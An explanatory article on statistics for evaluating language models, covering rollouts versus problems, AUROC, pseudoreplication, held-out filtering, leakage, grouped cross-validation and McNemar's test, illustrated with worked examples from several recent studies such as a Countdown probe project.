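# Matched pairs, one rollout per problem and held-out problems in the statistics of language model evaluation

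## Rollouts, problems, AUROC and lift: the basic quantities

A language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) of its answer at random from a probability distribution, so it can solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore ask each question several times. They then report the model's accuracy, how well some signal predicts which attempts succeed, or the gain from acting on that signal. How much to trust these numbers depends a good deal on what the evaluator counted as one observation.

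### Problems, rollouts and pass@1

A problem is one test question or task. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the model, including any reasoning it writes first. An evaluation with n problems and K rollouts per problem has n × K rollouts in total, so 500 problems with 16 rollouts each give 8,000.

Pass@1 is the probability that a single rollout is correct, averaged over problems. If a model solves three problems with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its pass@1 is 0.5. Evaluators can't observe these probabilities, so they estimate them from the share of correct rollouts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied whether a model's internal states predict its success, using four sampled solutions to each of 170 grade-school maths problems. Of the 680 solutions, 407 were correct, so the estimated pass@1 is about 60%.

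That figure depends on the model's settings as well as the model itself. When Kirin reran the protocol on 600 other problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct under the original limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the checker could read were correct. Many of the failures under the original limit had run out of tokens.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe score is the classifier's output for one rollout. A score of 0.9 means an estimated 90% chance that the rollout is correct. Lift is the gain in accuracy over a stated baseline, so a method that raises accuracy from 50% to 56% has a lift of 6 percentage points.

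### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's problems as a random draw from a much larger population of problems that nobody has written down. The model's average score on the benchmark estimates its average score over that population, which is the quantity of interest.

The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically change with a new set of problems. For n problems with one rollout each, marked right or wrong, it equals √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the observed accuracy. If a model solves 60 out of 100 problems, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

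A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For the same model, the interval is 50.4% to 69.6%. If many analysts each repeated the exercise with fresh problems, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Suppose one model solves 60 out of 100 problems and a second model solves 70 out of a different 100. The gap is 10 points and its standard error is √(0.24/100 + 0.21/100) = 6.7 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score of 1.49 and a p-value of about 0.14, so two equally good models would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 14 times in 100. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Readers often mistake the p-value for the probability that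 the two models are equally good.

All three calculations require n to be the number of independent observations. An analyst who uses the wrong n can't detect the mistake from the formulas alone.

### An AUROC by hand

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each cut-off on the score, the curve plots the share of correct rollouts above the cut-off against the share of incorrect rollouts above it. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains that the area is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Here, the positive cases are correct rollouts and the negative cases are incorrect ones. A useless score gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

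AUROC is an average over every combination of one correct and one incorrect rollout. Each combination counts as 1 if the correct rollout has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise. Here are six invented rollouts, two on each of three problems.

| Problem | Rollout | Outcome | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | correct | 0.9 |
| A | A2 | correct | 0.7 |
| B | B1 | correct | 0.6 |
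| B | B2 | incorrect | 0.7 |
| C | C1 | incorrect | 0.4 |
| C | C2 | incorrect | 0.2 |

Pairing each of the three correct rollouts with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons. A1 scores higher than all three incorrect rollouts, for 3 points. A2 ties with B2 and scores higher than the other two, for 2.5. B1 scores lower than B2 but higher than C1 and C2, for 2. The total is 7.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all six would not change it, because their ranking would stay the same.

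Now suppose someone uses the same scores to choose one rollout per problem. Whichever rollout is chosen, the answer is correct on A and wrong on C. On B, the incorrect rollout, B2, has the higher score and is chosen. Selection therefore solves one problem in three, whereas pass@1 for these rollouts is one half, so the lift is −17 percentage points despite an AUROC of 0.83. Eight of the nine comparisons in the AUROC are between rollouts from different problems, but selection depends only on the ninth, which compares the two rollouts for B. This difference between pooled and within-problem AUROC matters again for real probes.

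The number of comparisons also grows much faster than the data. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rates 109 CT images, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale. That makes 58 × 51 = 2,958 comparisons, with a total score of 2,642 points and so an area of 0.893. The data are still only 109 images, and Hanley and McNeil point out that the comparisons are not independent. Their standard error allows for the overlap.

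### Why 8,000 rollouts are not 8,000 independent facts

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour that emerges after fine-tuning, notes that rollouts on the same problem share the prompt's difficulty, its topic and any influence it has on the model. A hard problem tends to lower the scores of all its rollouts.

Suppose half the problems in a benchmark have a success probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. A random rollout on a random problem is correct half the time. But if the first rollout on a problem is correct, the problem is probably one of the easy ones, and the chance that a second is also correct rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the second rollout adds little new information.

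Real benchmarks can be this lopsided. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The intraclass correlation ρ, which is the share of the variation in single-run results that comes from differences between problems, had a median of 0.744 across models. Zhou, Wen and colleagues used a low sampling temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how random the sampling is) and warn that the figure may not carry over to higher temperatures.

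Survey statisticians have a standard correction for data of this kind, the design effect, 1 + (K − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of rollouts by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. With 500 problems and 16 rollouts each:

- If success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, an assumption that Miller uses in a worked example, ρ is 1/3. The design effect is 6, and 8,000 rollouts are worth about 1,330 independent ones.
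- At the median ρ that Zhou and colleagues measured, the design effect is 12.2 and the 8,000 are worth about 660.

Both figures exceed 500, so the extra rollouts add some information, but far less than their number suggests. For a model with 50% accuracy, the formula for independent observations gives a standard error of 0.56 percentage points when n is 8,000, while the corrected values are 1.4 and 1.9 points. To avoid this mistake, Miller recommends averaging the K marks for each problem first, then computing the standard error across those averages.

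*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper on cultural values in language models, calls the mistake pseudoreplication, a term from the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting model degradation, describes its extreme form. Suppose two models each repeat their own answers exactly on every rerun. The reruns add no information about which model is better. Yet if one model is even slightly ahead on the first run, an analyst who counts each rerun as new data can push the p-value as close to zero as they like by rerunning the benchmark.

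Sometimes the published counts are not enough to calculate the relevant rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that on four prompts the model gave a response that was more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The rate per response is more relevant to a user, but it can't be calculated because the card does not give the number of harmful responses.

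The 8,000 rollouts count as separate draws only if the question is how well the model does on these exact 500 problems. The problems are then fixed, and all the remaining uncertainty comes from sampling the answers. The pooled formula is still wrong in this case, because it counts stable differences in difficulty between problems as noise. On their benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. Most claims about a model or a training method concern new problems.

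### The Countdown study

A student project from Stanford's course CS 224R involves all of these quantities. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with about half a billion parameters, on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. Both the model and the puzzle appear in the course's default project specification, *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. Each problem gives three or four small integers and a target, and the model must write an equation that uses every integer once and reaches the target. For example, given 97, 11 and 46 and the target 62, it can write 97 − 46 + 11 = 62.

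A rule-based checker scores each answer 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 if it finds no readable answer. The students started with a version of the model already trained on worked solutions and gave it 100 steps of reinforcement learning. They used REINFORCE leave-one-out, which samples several answers to each problem and makes an answer more likely if its reward is higher than the average of the others. In the main version, the reward was the checker's score.

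For evaluation they generated 500 new problems by program and sampled 16 rollouts for each. The linear probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Its input is the hidden state from the model's sixteenth layer at the marker that closes the reasoning, just before the model writes an answer. Rollouts in this study often contain more than one answer. The probe predicts whether the first answer after the marker is correct, while the checker's reward in training depended on the last answer, so "correct" does not always refer to the same equation.

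The report makes three kinds of claim. The first is an AUROC for the probe score. The second is the lift over pass@1 from using the probe to pick the highest-scoring of the 16 rollouts on each problem. Both use the 406 of the 500 problems that did not overlap with the training data. The third uses all 500 problems and is the difference in accuracy between two trained models, one rewarded with the checker's mark and the other with that mark multiplied by the probe score. This difference is statistically significant if every rollout counts as an independent observation, but not if the analysis keeps one rollout per problem.

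This is coursework that has not been peer reviewed. It covers one kind of puzzle and one family of small models, and most of its experiments use only the 0.5B model, so its results are weak evidence about larger systems or other tasks. But Yeung and Ramaswamy report both analyses of the accuracy difference and do not claim an improvement based on the more favorable one.

The three claims need different comparisons. With 406 problems, nearly every pair of a correct and an incorrect rollout comes from two different problems, so the AUROC mostly reflects comparisons between problems. Selecting among the 16 rollouts can change the result only on problems where some are correct and others are not. The accuracy difference is easiest to judge when both models attempt the same problems, so neither has an easier set.

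| Claim | What it asserts | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Correct rollouts tend to have higher probe scores than incorrect ones | Different problems |
| Lift from selection | The highest-scoring of 16 rollouts is correct more often than a single rollout | The same problem with two outcomes |
| Accuracy difference | One way of training gives more correct answers than another | The same problem with two models |

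## Choosing and filtering the held-out problems

To support a claim about new problems, a test set should exclude problems that the model trained on, problems very close to those, and problems that the analyst used to fit or tune the score under test. New problems are also unusable if their reference answers are wrong. Evaluators deal with these cases one after another, ideally before they look at any results.

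### Problems the model trained on

A model may have memorised the answers to problems in its training data, so its accuracy on them overstates its accuracy on equally hard new problems. If an evaluator leaves such problems in, the model's overall accuracy drops on a newly written test.

Yeung and Ramaswamy started with a ready-made test split of 50 Countdown problems but judged it too small for their paired comparisons. At 50% accuracy with one rollout per problem, 50 problems give a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. They instead generated 500 problems with identical formatting and removed the 94 that overlapped with the pool used for reinforcement learning, leaving 406.

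The 94 seen problems make up 94/500 = 0.188 of the set. If accuracy is a on unseen problems and a + g on seen ones, the average over all 500 is a + 0.188g. If accuracy is 10 points higher on seen problems, keeping the 94 therefore adds 1.9 points to the reported accuracy.

Removing them increases the standard error by about 11% (√(500/406) = 1.11). At 50% accuracy with one rollout per problem, it rises from 2.24 to 2.48 points. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and squared standard error, so with a 10-point gap it is 2.9 points for the full 500 and 2.5 for the 406. Keeping all 500 would be slightly more accurate if the gap were below about 6 points, but an evaluator rarely knows the gap in advance. The confidence interval also doesn't account for the bias, and sampling more rollouts doesn't reduce that bias.

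Removing overlaps can also change the difficulty of a test. Far fewer Countdown puzzles exist with three integers than with four, so the three-integer puzzles, which are probably easier, are more likely to be duplicated by chance. If so, the remaining 406 problems would be a little harder than the original 500, even for a model with no memory of the 94 that were removed. Comparing the share of three-integer problems before and after the filter would show whether this happened.

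The students' filter covers only the reinforcement learning pool. They mention no check against the worked solutions from the model's earlier training.

### Near-duplicates

Listing the integers in a Countdown problem as 46, 97 and 11 instead of 97, 11 and 46, with the same target of 62, changes the prompt but not the puzzle. A filter that removes only identical text would miss the reordered copy. Changing the target to 40 makes a different puzzle, though its solution, 97 − 46 − 11, differs from the old one by a single sign. Whether that counts as new depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. Yeung and Ramaswamy do not say how they matched problems, so a reader can't tell whether reordered copies remain among the 406. For Countdown, sorting the integers in each problem before comparing would catch all such copies.

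Word problems are harder to match. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) assembled 35,854 maths problems for *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. After making spacing and capitalisation uniform, they checked the problems against several well-known test sets and found no matches. The check would miss a paraphrased or reformatted copy, as they point out, so the result rules out little beyond verbatim overlap.

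If near-duplicates remain in a test set, accuracy will tend to be highest on the problems most similar to the training data. An evaluator with access to that data can sort the test problems by similarity to their nearest training problem to check for this pattern.

### Why the Countdown study has both 406 and 500 problems

Yeung and Ramaswamy use all 500 problems to compare training methods but only the 406 for the probe results, and they do not explain why. They call the larger set "held-out 500 prompts" and report 8,000 rollouts, so they do mean 500. In their limitations, they say that they filtered 500 problems to 406, but they don't mention that one set of results seems to use the unfiltered set.

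Accuracy is higher on the larger set, but this is poor evidence that the model memorised some of the problems. The model trained on the checker's reward scores 54.9% on the 406. On the 500, it scores 58.3% counting its first answer and 60.7% counting its last. The 54.9% comes from one rollout per problem and has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The runs on the 500 also used a "fixed-stop sampler", apparently a change to the rule that ends generation, which could affect accuracy by itself.

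For the comparison between training methods, the level of accuracy matters less than whether overlap helps one model more than the other. If the two models have gaps g₁ and g₂ between seen and unseen problems, the measured difference is:

difference on unseen problems + 0.188 × (g₁ − g₂)

If the two models' gaps are equal, the overlap doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained both models for 100 steps from the same starting point with the same settings, so similar gaps are plausible. The model with the probe in its reward scored 2.8 points higher on first answers. For overlap alone to produce this lead, that model's gap would have to be about 15 points larger than the other's. That seems unlikely, and the students could check it by recomputing the difference on the 406 problems, which requires no new samples.

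There are several situations in which the overlap would not cancel:

- Only one of the models trained on the overlapping problems, as when an evaluator compares a model after reinforcement learning with the version before it.
- One model trained for longer, or with a method that encourages more memorisation.
- Both models solve all the seen problems. These then contribute no difference, and the measured gap shrinks to 81% of the gap on unseen problems.

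Developers can also give one system more exposure to the benchmark than another. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) compares two systems that turn business questions into database queries. Both used the same language model, so any benchmark answers it had memorised could help either system. But Ai improved one system while examining the benchmark's questions and did not tune the baseline comparably. Ai acknowledges this and does not claim that the measured accuracy carries over to other data.

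A weaker version of the same concern applies to Countdown. Yeung and Ramaswamy don't say which problems they used to fit the probe in one model's reward. If these were evaluation problems, information about them could have reached that model and not the other. A linear probe can carry very little such information, so the effect is probably small.

### Problems used to fit the probe

Leakage can inflate a probe's test results even when the language model has never seen the test problems. Suppose an analyst fits the probe on ten rollouts of a problem and tests it on the other six. If the model usually solves this problem, the probe can learn to recognise it and give all its rollouts high scores. The probe would then seem to judge answers well without having learned anything that applies to a new problem.

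Grouped cross-validation prevents this. The analyst divides the problems into, for example, five folds and keeps all rollouts of a problem in the same fold. A probe fitted on four folds scores the fifth, and the analyst repeats this until every fold has been scored. Every rollout then has a score from a probe fitted only on other problems. Yeung and Ramaswamy did this with the 406 problems, which puts about 81 problems and 1,300 rollouts in each fold. Near-duplicates, such as a puzzle and a reordered version of it, should also share a fold, since separating them could reintroduce the leak.

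Splitting the rollouts at random instead would leave almost no problems held out. Subhnil and colleagues sampled four rollouts for nearly all of their problems. If 70% of rollouts are randomly assigned to training, the chance that a test rollout shares its problem with no training rollout is 0.3³ = 2.7%, so about 97% of test rollouts should share a problem with the training data. The figure was 97.6% when they tried such a split. With 16 rollouts per problem and five folds, it would be practically 100%.

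They then measured how the leak affected their results, using reasoning models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The AUROC for predicting whether an attempt was correct barely changed. It was 0.814 for the smaller model and 0.809 for the larger with the grouped split, and 0.8165 for both with the random split.

A more detailed result changed much more. Subhnil and colleagues sorted failed attempts into types by sampling continuations from many points along each one. In one type, the right answer was reachable at first but became unreachable partway through, while in another it stayed reachable to the end. They estimated how much more often the probe mistook the first type than the second for correct answers, adjusting for problem difficulty and three other variables, and decided in advance to disregard any difference below 8 percentage points.

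| Difference in the probe's miss rate | Split by problem | Split by attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model | 3.7 points (1.2 to 6.4) | 8.5 points (6.1 to 11.0) |
| 8B model | 12.5 points (10.4 to 14.3) | 11.9 points (9.9 to 13.7) |

The careless split would have moved the smaller model's difference from below the threshold to above it, but would have had almost no effect for the larger model. An analyst who compared only the AUROCs under the two splits would have concluded that the leak was harmless. This is one study with one family of models, so it is weak evidence of how large such effects usually are, but it shows that a leak can change other results computed from the same probe even when the AUROC is stable.

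### Layers, thresholds and the best of many scores

Grouped cross-validation fits the probe's weights without using the test problems. Those problems can still influence decisions that the analyst makes after seeing the cross-validated results, such as which layer of the model to read or where to set a threshold.

Every measured score contains some luck, so the option with the highest score tends to be one that got lucky. If three options are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. With 20 options, it will be too high by 1.87. Options tested on the same rollouts usually have similar errors, which makes the inflation smaller.

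Yeung and Ramaswamy tried three layers and chose layer 16 as their main one without giving a reason. With only three options and an AUROC of about 0.98, this can't have mattered much. They used a probe score of 0.95 to decide when to stop resampling, 0.86 to decide when to withhold an answer, and 0.35 to choose among several answers in one rollout. These thresholds are harder to assess because they report the resulting accuracies on the same 406 problems and mention no separate set for tuning. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from thresholds that happen to suit these problems, in which case the same thresholds would give a smaller gain on a new set.

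Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, measured this kind of inflation. They tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, as a detector of failures such as deception and prompt injection in other models' outputs. For each benchmark they had between 15 and 40 strategies, meaning ways of wording the questions and combining the answers. Reporting the best strategy on each benchmark would have been misleading, so they used a split-half check:

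1. Divide the items into two halves, keeping items from the same source together.
2. Choose the best strategy on one half.
3. Record that strategy's AUROC on the other half.
4. Repeat with 20 different splits and average the results.

Measured this way, questions tailored to each benchmark beat a generic question by a median of 0.006 AUROC, with an interval of −0.004 to 0.015. Choosing and scoring the tailored strategies on the same items would have overstated their AUROC by 0.008, which is more than the gain. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the tailored questions, because Guo and colleagues compared them with the best of five versions of the generic question, chosen using the scoring items. Even so, the results do little to justify the extra effort of tailoring.

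In a split-half check, the analyst chooses with only half the data and will sometimes choose worse. Nested cross-validation wastes less data. The analyst picks the layer and threshold using only the four fitting folds, applies them to the fifth, and repeats this with each fold held out in turn. Subhnil and colleagues instead chose their layers by how well a probe predicted correctness, without using the failure types. That protects their results on failure types, but it gives less protection to the correctness AUROC, which they used to choose the layers.

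The strictest approach is to set some problems aside and use them only once. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) asked whether signals from the first 512 tokens of an attempt predict success better than the problem's difficulty does. Bulut fixed the signals, the statistical model and the criterion for success in advance, then ran a single test on 17 reserved problems. The early signals raised the AUROC by 0.026, with an interval of −0.054 to 0.167. Bulut then tried four other window lengths, labelled as post hoc. A 256-token window raised the AUROC by 0.092, and the other three made the prediction worse. An analyst who tried all five and reported only the best would have claimed more than three times the gain from the planned test. The drawback of the planned test is its wide interval, which leaves a moderate effect possible.

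### Faulty items

Some benchmark items have wrong reference answers or a grader that rejects correct ones. These errors limit the accuracy a model can reach, and they lower the AUROC of a good score because some of its correct predictions are counted as mistakes. Common signs are that strong models are all marked wrong on the same few items, or that a detector's confident prediction contradicts the label and turns out to be correct.

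Guo and colleagues looked for the second sign and found defects in three benchmarks. The labels in one were supposed to record whether a model had followed an instruction hidden in its input, but they tracked whether the model had done the hidden task accurately. This kind of search finds faults that lower the detector's score but misses faults that raise it, so removing only the known faults would inflate the score. A fair audit also checks a random sample of the items where detector and label agree. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping affected benchmarks in their averages when there were enough items to score.

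Correcting a label is usually safer than deleting the problem. In the study by Subhnil and colleagues, the grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, such as "true" when the reference answer was "yes". Correcting these labels changed the probe's miss rates by less than two points. Removing every problem with a yes/no or single-letter answer discarded 47% of the 4B model's failed attempts and widened the interval for the 3.7-point difference in the table above so that it extended to 8.5 points. With the full data, the interval had been below the 8-point minimum, so the removal made it impossible to rule out a difference that large.

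Removing problems can also raise a result above the required threshold. Subhnil and colleagues required a classifier of failure types to beat the best alternative by 0.05 AUROC. On the smaller model, the margin was 0.049. After they removed problems with doubtful labels, it rose to 0.065. Of the removed problems, 62% were of one failure type, so they were not a random sample, and removing them reduced the alternatives' accuracy more than the classifier's. They kept 0.049 as their main result and reported 0.065 as a check.

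### Exclusions made after seeing results

Once an analyst has seen which items each system got right, every decision to exclude an item can favour one side, even if nobody intends it. Ai's text-to-SQL study shows how to deal with this openly. The benchmark had 44 questions, and Ai removed six:

- Two had reference queries that could count the same row more than once.
- Two gave wrong results because the test database rounds when it divides whole numbers.
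- One used a date function that the test database doesn't support.
- One involved a dispute about which columns the answer should contain.

Ai drew up this list while checking the reference answers, after inspecting the systems' outputs. Ai then froze the list and applied it to both systems before the final scoring, and states that it was not planned in advance. The study also gives the results for all 44 questions. In the table below, a system solves a question if it is correct on all three runs, and the middle column is calculated by subtraction.

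| Result | 38 kept | Six removed | All 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems solve it | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Only the new system solves it | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Only the baseline solves it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither solves it | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| p-value | 0.00003 | | 0.00014 |

The exclusions removed the only question that the baseline alone had solved. They also removed the disputed question, which the new system alone had solved, so they were not simply a way to hide failures. When all 44 questions count, the new system's success rate falls from 97.4% to 86.4% and its lead falls from 42 points to 36. It is still clearly ahead, so that result doesn't depend on the exclusions. The lower success rate is not a fair measure of the system either, because it includes questions with broken references.

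Exclusions that don't depend on how the models performed can be made at any time without introducing this kind of bias. Yeung and Ramaswamy could still exclude the 94 Countdown problems, for example, because whether a problem appears in the training pool doesn't depend on which models solved it in the evaluation.

### Selecting problems by noisy outcomes

Evaluators sometimes want problems of a certain difficulty, often those that a model solves on some attempts but not others. A few attempts measure this poorly. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem will both succeed and fail at least once in four attempts about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴). A set chosen this way contains many problems that are easier or harder than they look, and evaluators won't see this if they measure difficulty with the same attempts they used to choose the problems.

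Bulut avoided this by selecting problems with one set of attempts and measuring with another. For the largest group of problems, two models each made three short attempts per problem, and Bulut kept the problems with one to five successes out of six. This screen was outcome-blind because Bulut fixed the rule before any results from the main experiment existed. An earlier screen had selected problems that the models could solve with up to 16,384 tokens, but the experiment tested continuations of 1,024 tokens. That screen produced four usable events when the plan required six, so Bulut recorded it as a failure and changed the screen before collecting the next batch.

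A later step in the same study shows how much selection can distort results. Bulut cut solutions off partway and had the model finish each one four times. For 148 of these partial solutions, one to three of the four continuations were correct, which suggested an intermediate chance of success. The model then tried to finish each of the 148 four more times.

| Correct out of four new attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
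|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 37 | 37 | 28 | 21 | 25 |

All 148 cases were intermediate on the first four attempts because they were selected for that result, and 86 (58%) were intermediate again on the new attempts. Many cases therefore seem to have an intermediate chance of success, but the original attempts made the group look more consistent than it was. Pooling the two sets of attempts would remove only part of this exaggeration, because half of the data would still come from the attempts used to select the cases.

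Even a careful screen narrows the claim an evaluator can make. Bulut's 89 problems were chosen for their difficulty, so Bulut presents the counts as a description of that set and does not estimate how common the behaviour is among maths problems in general.

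## Forming matched pairs and counting the denominator

Evaluators use "matched pairs" for two designs. A model pair is the results of two models on the same problem, and it helps show which model is more accurate. An outcome pair is one correct and one incorrect rollout by the same model on the same problem, and it helps show whether a score can distinguish correct rollouts from incorrect ones. Both members of a pair come from the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't explain a difference between them. But in either design some problems contribute nothing to the comparison, so a benchmark of several hundred problems may yield only a few dozen useful pairs.

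### Model pairs and McNemar's test

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 200 problems once, with these invented results:

| | B correct | B incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| A incorrect | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

Model A solves 70% of the problems and model B solves 64%, a difference of 6 percentage points. The 110 problems that both solve and the 42 that neither solves contribute equally to the two scores, so the difference comes entirely from the 48 discordant pairs. Only A solves the problem in 30 of these pairs, and only B solves it in the other 18.

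McNemar's test uses only these 48. If the models were equally accurate, a discordant pair would be as likely to favour A as B, so the number favouring B would behave like the number of heads in 48 tosses of a fair coin. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compare several ways to turn the counts into a p-value. The three main ones give:

- **Asymptotic:** divide the difference between the two discordant counts by the square root of their sum and treat the result as a z-score. Here it is (30 − 18)/√48 = 1.73, so p = 0.083.
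- **Exact:** add up the coin-toss probabilities of 18 or fewer heads, which come to 0.056, and double the sum. This gives p = 0.111.
- **Mid-p:** subtract the probability of exactly 18 heads, 0.026, from the exact p-value. This gives p = 0.085.

The exact test is conservative because the counts are whole numbers. With 48 discordant pairs, a split of 31 to 17 has an exact p-value of 0.060, and the next split, 32 to 16, has one of 0.029. The test's false positive rate at the 5% level is therefore only 2.9%. Fagerland and colleagues calculated this rate for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The asymptotic test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%.

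Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, or the asymptotic test if the false positive rate can slightly exceed the nominal level, and advise against ever using the exact test. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing clinical AI models, also notes that analysts often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples. The choice can decide whether a result is significant at the 5% level. In one of Fagerland and colleagues' medical examples, 16 patients gained a complete response during treatment and 6 lost it, which gives an exact p-value of 0.053 and a mid-p value of 0.035. An evaluator should therefore choose the test before seeing the counts.

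Ignoring the pairs that agree makes very little difference. Fagerland and colleagues also tried a more complex test that includes them. On the same medical data, where 139 of 161 patients had no change, it gave a p-value of 0.034.

Ignoring the pairing costs more. If the two models had answered separate sets of 200 problems, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.7 × 0.3/200 + 0.64 × 0.36/200) = 4.7 points, with a p-value of 0.20. For paired data with n problems and discordant counts b and c, it is:

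√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With these counts, that comes to 3.4 points. Pairing narrows the 95% interval for the gain from [−3.2, 15.2] points to [−0.7, 12.7]. It helps here because the models tend to solve the same problems. Both solve 110 of them, compared with the 90 or so expected if their successes were unrelated. To match the paired precision with separate sets, each model would need about 370 problems. The paired interval still includes zero, so the gain is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

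### A gain out of 200 and a win rate out of 48

An evaluator could describe the same table as a 6-point gain for A or as a 62.5% win rate, since A wins 30 of the 48 discordant pairs. Both figures are correct, but the gain is a share of all 200 problems and the win rate is a share of the 48 on which the models disagree. The models disagree on 24% of problems, and A wins 62.5% of those to B's 37.5%, a difference of 25 points, so the gain is 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06. A third convention counts each agreement as half a win, which makes A's win rate 53% of all 200 problems.

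If a report gives a win rate of 62.5% and mentions 200 problems, a reader may assume 125 wins and 75 losses. Those counts would give a p-value of 0.0004, while the actual counts give 0.083.

A higher win rate doesn't imply a larger gain either. Wilson (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, gives an example with 1,000 matched pairs in which one member of each pair receives a treatment. Both members succeed in 100 pairs, neither succeeds in 800, only the treated one succeeds in 70 and only the untreated one in 30. The treated side wins 70% of the discordant pairs, more than model A does, but its gain is only 4 points. The p-value is also far lower, about 0.00006, because there are more discordant pairs and they are less evenly split.

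Adding 1,800 easy problems that both models solve would shrink A's gain from 6 points to 0.6 but wouldn't change the win rate or the p-value from McNemar's test. Evaluators who publish all four counts let readers calculate any of these figures.

These calculations assume one rollout per model per problem. If each model had 16 rollouts per problem, pairing them one by one would produce 3,200 pairs, which McNemar's test would wrongly treat as independent.

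### How often a problem yields outcome pairs

A problem yields outcome pairs only if the model both solves it and fails it. Suppose each of K independent rollouts is correct with probability p. The chance that all are correct is p^K and the chance that all are incorrect is (1 − p)^K. Every other result is mixed, so the chance of a mixed-outcome problem is:

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

| Success probability | 2 rollouts | 4 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
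|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | over 99% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 59% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 19% | 56% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 4% | 15% |

The formula is symmetric in success and failure, so a problem with a 5% success rate is as likely to be mixed as one with 95%. Sampling more rollouts makes many of these problems mixed, but most problems with a 1% or 99% success rate are still not mixed after 16 rollouts.

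Putting the benchmark's average accuracy into the formula correctly predicts the number of mixed problems only if all problems are equally hard. For an average of 55% and 16 rollouts, the formula predicts that nearly every problem is mixed. If success probabilities are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected share is 1 − 2/(K + 1), or 88% for 16 rollouts. The share can be far lower on real benchmarks. For a typical model, only about 20 of Zhou and colleagues' 99 programming problems were mixed.

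Kirin had this shortage on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that the model answers correctly about 95% of the time. If every problem had a success probability of 0.95, four rollouts on each of 2,000 problems would give about 370 mixed problems. Kirin found 93, which gave 253 pairs. Some of the shortfall comes from uneven difficulty and some from excluding answers that were unreadable or stated a result too early. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 53% of the pairs, with an interval of 45% to 61%, so the test could neither detect nor rule out a moderate effect.

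### Which problems the result describes

A within-problem comparison covers only the problems that a particular model, at a particular temperature, both solved and failed in K attempts. The problems it always solved or always failed don't matter for choosing among rollouts, because every choice gives the same result. For deciding when to withhold an answer, though, the problems that the model never solved may matter most. A score could be high for every rollout on those problems, and comparing correct with incorrect rollouts on the same problem would not reveal it.

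Kirin's main result comes from a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. The model answered 1,164 synthetic logic questions four times each, and a probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of each answer. Kirin kept only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. This left 130 questions with both a correct and an incorrect answer, which gave 237 outcome pairs. Of these, 73 pairs from 43 questions were held out. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of the 73, an AUROC of 0.740 with an interval of 0.636 to 0.831. Kirin had planned this test before generating the data. A later cross-validated check on all 237 pairs gave 71%, with an interval of 65% to 77%.

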